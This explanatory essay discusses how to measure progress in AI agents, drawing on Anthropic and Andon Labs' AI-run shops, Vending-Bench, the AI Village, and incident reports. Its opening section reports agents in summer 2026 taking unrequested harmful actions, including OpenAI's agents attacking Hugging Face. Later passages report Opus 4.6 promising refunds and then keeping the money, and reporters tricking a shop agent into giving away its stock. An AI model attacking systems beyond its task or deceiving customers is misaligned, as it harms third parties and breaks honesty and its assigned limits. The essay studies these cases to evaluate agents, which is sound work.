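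### The incidents of summer 2026

Incident reports are another kind of record. In the summer of 2026, agents at AI companies took long series of harmful actions that nobody had asked for, most notably when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These events are good evidence of persistence and initiative, because the agents dealt with obstacles and found intermediate goals that no person had suggested. Agents in 2023 could rarely do this even for a task as simple as making a birthday card.

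An agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter has shown that it can do something difficult, but also that it won't keep to its assigned job, so such incidents are not evidence of dependable work. The public hears about them because they did damage, and nobody has counted the runs in which agents tried something similar and failed.

The incidents also affect how to interpret later records. After discovering the July attack, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Activity fell sharply, although the models were as capable as the week before. Similar caution can cause the overhang Anthropic describes, since users may have good reason to give an agent less freedom than it could use.

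## Judging progress by repeating the same experiment

Repeating an experiment can separate improvements in agents from changes in what users ask for, because the tester decides what stays the same. Company records can't fully do this. But people often compare experiments that have little in common. For example, Piltch's Auto-GPT website of 2023 and the CRUX team's iPhone app of 2026 differed in task, budget and human help as well as in the agent. Agents had clearly improved by 2026, but comparing these two experiments can't show by how much, or how much of the improvement came from the model.

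For a repeat to measure progress, the tester has to keep five things the same:

- the task, including the starting materials and the people the agent deals with;
- the tools and the rest of the scaffold;
- the budget, in money, time and number of attempts;
- the help that people may give, before and during the run;
- the grading, preferably by people who don't know which version they are judging.

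Testers can rarely repeat an experiment exactly. Websites change, and if the price of using models falls, $100 buys more work than it did a year earlier, so the tester has to decide whether to keep the same dollar budget or the same limit on how much text the model may process. A new model's training data may also include accounts of the first experiment.

### Changing the model and the scaffold separately

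Testers usually want to give a new model better tools as well, and then they can't tell which of the two helped. They can find out by running all four combinations. Suppose an agent runs a small shop, and its average weekly profit in each case is as follows:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | $0 |
| New model | −$10 | $70 |

Profit rose by $120 a week between the first shop and the last, but a comparison of those two shops alone can't show how much of the gain came from the new model. The new model adds $40 with the old scaffold and $70 with the new one, so its share is 33 per cent if the model is changed first and 58 per cent if the scaffold is changed first. Both figures are valid because the new model makes better use of the new tools, and $30 of the gain appears only when the shop has both.

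Each combination of model and scaffold needs several runs, or testers could mistake one lucky week for a better model. They also have to run the old model while its maker still offers it. The Pokémon streams did not include an older model in the newer scaffold.

### Four versions of an AI-run shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, have repeated one experiment in public several times. In each run, an agent based on Claude runs a shop and tries to make a profit.

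| Version | Model | Human help | Money | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, about a month in spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | A loss | First version |
| Second phase, several months to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | People restocked, stood between the agent and every purchase, and got it out of trouble | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Model, instructions, tools, number of agents, products and sites |
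| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, late 2025 | Set-ups from both phases | People stocked the machine | Lost hundreds of dollars | Customers, who were trying to trick the agent |
| San Francisco store, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening | Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and employs the staff | $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September | Almost everything, including the kind of business |

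Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs to request physical work at an hourly rate.

Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful items. But it was a poor trader. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, an office craze, for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's staff, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

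Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely happened because the model lacked scaffolding, such as clearer instructions and better business software. It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to discounts. These guesses were reasonable, but to test them Anthropic would have had to give the same model the better tools first.

### What improved in the second phase

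Instead, almost everything changed at once. In its second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes newer models, revised instructions, a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. An agent called Seymour Cash became chief executive, and another, Clothius, designed merchandise. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit.

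Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic's data can't show how much of this was due to the newer models. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was an instruction that Claudius research the price and delivery time of a requested product before answering, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. The old model might have benefited from the same rule. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

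The chief executive, Seymour Cash, shows why a tester should count more than one thing. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

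The project could have supported a much better comparison. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company's network had seven machines, six models and more than 500 users, with total sales of over $14,000. If the company had kept the scaffold fixed and moved the models between machines every few weeks, in random order, each model would have served every group of customers. Differences in profit would then have been due to the models or to chance.

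### Two newsrooms

Good-natured colleagues are an easy test, so Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Having the same people test both versions improved on the office experiment. But each version combined a model with a scaffold, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects, and anyone who attacks one version first gets practice for the second.

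The result also limits what the office profits can show. Claudius had become better at honest business, but someone determined to cheat it could still do so, and a shop open to the public can't keep such people out.

The agent did better in a later newsroom test. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when about 25 *Fortune* employees tested the agent in June 2026, it refused to accept a forged letter. That may be a sign of progress, but the *Fortune* staff gave the agent a different task, and refusing one forgery doesn't show that it would have resisted weeks of pressure from the *Journal*'s reporters.

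### The store in San Francisco

Andon Market is a much larger project than a refrigerator. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the store has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees, and that its agent, Luna, was given $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna hired painters and a contractor, interviewed the staff, and chose the stock and the prices.

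SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna, the AI running the store, struggled with. The company also employs and pays the staff, and steps in when needed. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*.

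NDTV reported in April that the store had lost $13,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna had spent about $13,000. The difference matters because a new shop may still recover the money it spent on its first stock. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Luna calculated that the store had to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it looks too low. Rent alone is about $250 a day, so if the goods cost half their selling price, $500 of sales would just cover the goods and the rent, leaving nothing for wages.

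The latest figures come from a reporter's visit for the news site SFGATE, which Slashdot relayed in September. Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so how well Luna has traded depends heavily on whether the $40,000 drop includes rent. Profit is a doubtful measure here anyway, because the founders never expected the store to be lucrative and its lead employee told a reporter that they weren't pushing sales, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

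Accounts also differ on who runs the store. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make most decisions without human input, citing examples such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. SFGATE's reporter thought that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist (Slashdot relays the same interview). An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, and the clerk sees only what happens on the shop floor. Andon Labs could settle this by publishing a log of Luna's decisions that shows which ones a person approved or reversed.

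The losses don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is worse at business than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran a profitable refrigerator. The refrigerator had captive customers and no commercial rent to cover. A boutique can also fail under a competent human manager, and nobody has tested one in the same shop.

The store may still become a useful repeated experiment. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders plan to swap in newer models as companies release them. The lease, location and much of the software could then stay the same. But each new model would inherit the previous one's stock and reputation, so a better manager might spend its first months selling leftover stock, such as candles.

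### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs can repeat the experiment properly in Vending-Bench, a simulation it published before the office shop opened. An agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order goods, set prices and pay a daily fee. The rules and starting position are the same in every run, whichever model is tested.

Results from the original version varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 at the end of its five runs, but its worst run finished below the starting $500. The human baseline, which IntuitionLabs gives as $844, came from one person playing once, so it is a poor guide to how people in general would do.

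According to Steel.dev, a website that catalogues agent benchmarks, runs went wrong when an agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then fell into a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. Every model had such runs. They showed no clear link to how full the model's context window was, and the agents had unlimited external memory, so the trouble seems to lie in how agents looked up and used their notes rather than in a lack of space.

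With such a spread, five runs give only a rough average. If the final balances have a standard deviation of $1,200, the 95 per cent interval around an average of $2,200 extends about $1,500 in each direction. Each real shop is a single run, which gives no spread from which to calculate an interval.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder version that followed, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about $3,800, Claude Opus 4.5 about $5,000, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The models' scores can't be compared with those from the first version because the rules are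 different.

This is better evidence than Project Vend that the models improved at running a business, since the task stayed the same while the models changed. However, the amount an agent earns doesn't show how it earned it. Claudius was too generous to customers, whereas Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 sometimes promised customers a refund and then kept the money.

In both the simulation and the real shops, newer models do better and agents can go badly off course in a long run. These findings are not fully independent, because Andon Labs built the second version of the simulation partly on what it had learned from real machines. The results differ for the early models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its simulated runs, yet the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money in Anthropic's office. That month in the office may have been one of the bad runs that every model has. But the office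 also had customers who kept looking for ways to get free tungsten, and the first simulation had no such customers. Real shops also have to deal with permits and late employees, which the simulation leaves out.

### Failures that came back

Claudius invented facts in 2025. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or how Claudius recovered.

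Loops persisted into the second phase, when Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic eventually stopped these exchanges with firmer instructions, so their end isn't evidence of a better model. In 2026, Luna repeatedly looked at photographs of the floor, mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster, and asked a clerk to pick it up.

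Agents also still lose track of their own decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it had written itself. This resembles Claudius's return to discount codes. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) relays this and other ordering mistakes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

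Such stories show that these failures still happened in 2026, but not whether they had become rarer. Anthropic's figures for discounts and refunds are more useful because they include every case. A similar count of invented facts per 1,000 messages would let readers compare years.

The AI Village, which the group AI Digest opened in April 2025, has the same difficulty with a wider range of tasks. Several agents built on models from different companies each have their own computer and share a group chat while the public watches. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000. Later goals included holding an event for people to attend and running competing merchandise shops. While planning the event, the agents relied for a time on a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist.

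Watching the same village for a long time is a good way to learn which kinds of failure recur, and the chat and recordings let outsiders check the organisers' account. But raising money and running a shop give agents different opportunities to make false claims, and the number of agents and the public's involvement have also changed. A fall in false claims from one goal to the next could therefore have several causes. To measure improvement, AI Digest would have to set the charity goal again, with the original tools and time limit, for one group of new agents and one group of the old ones.
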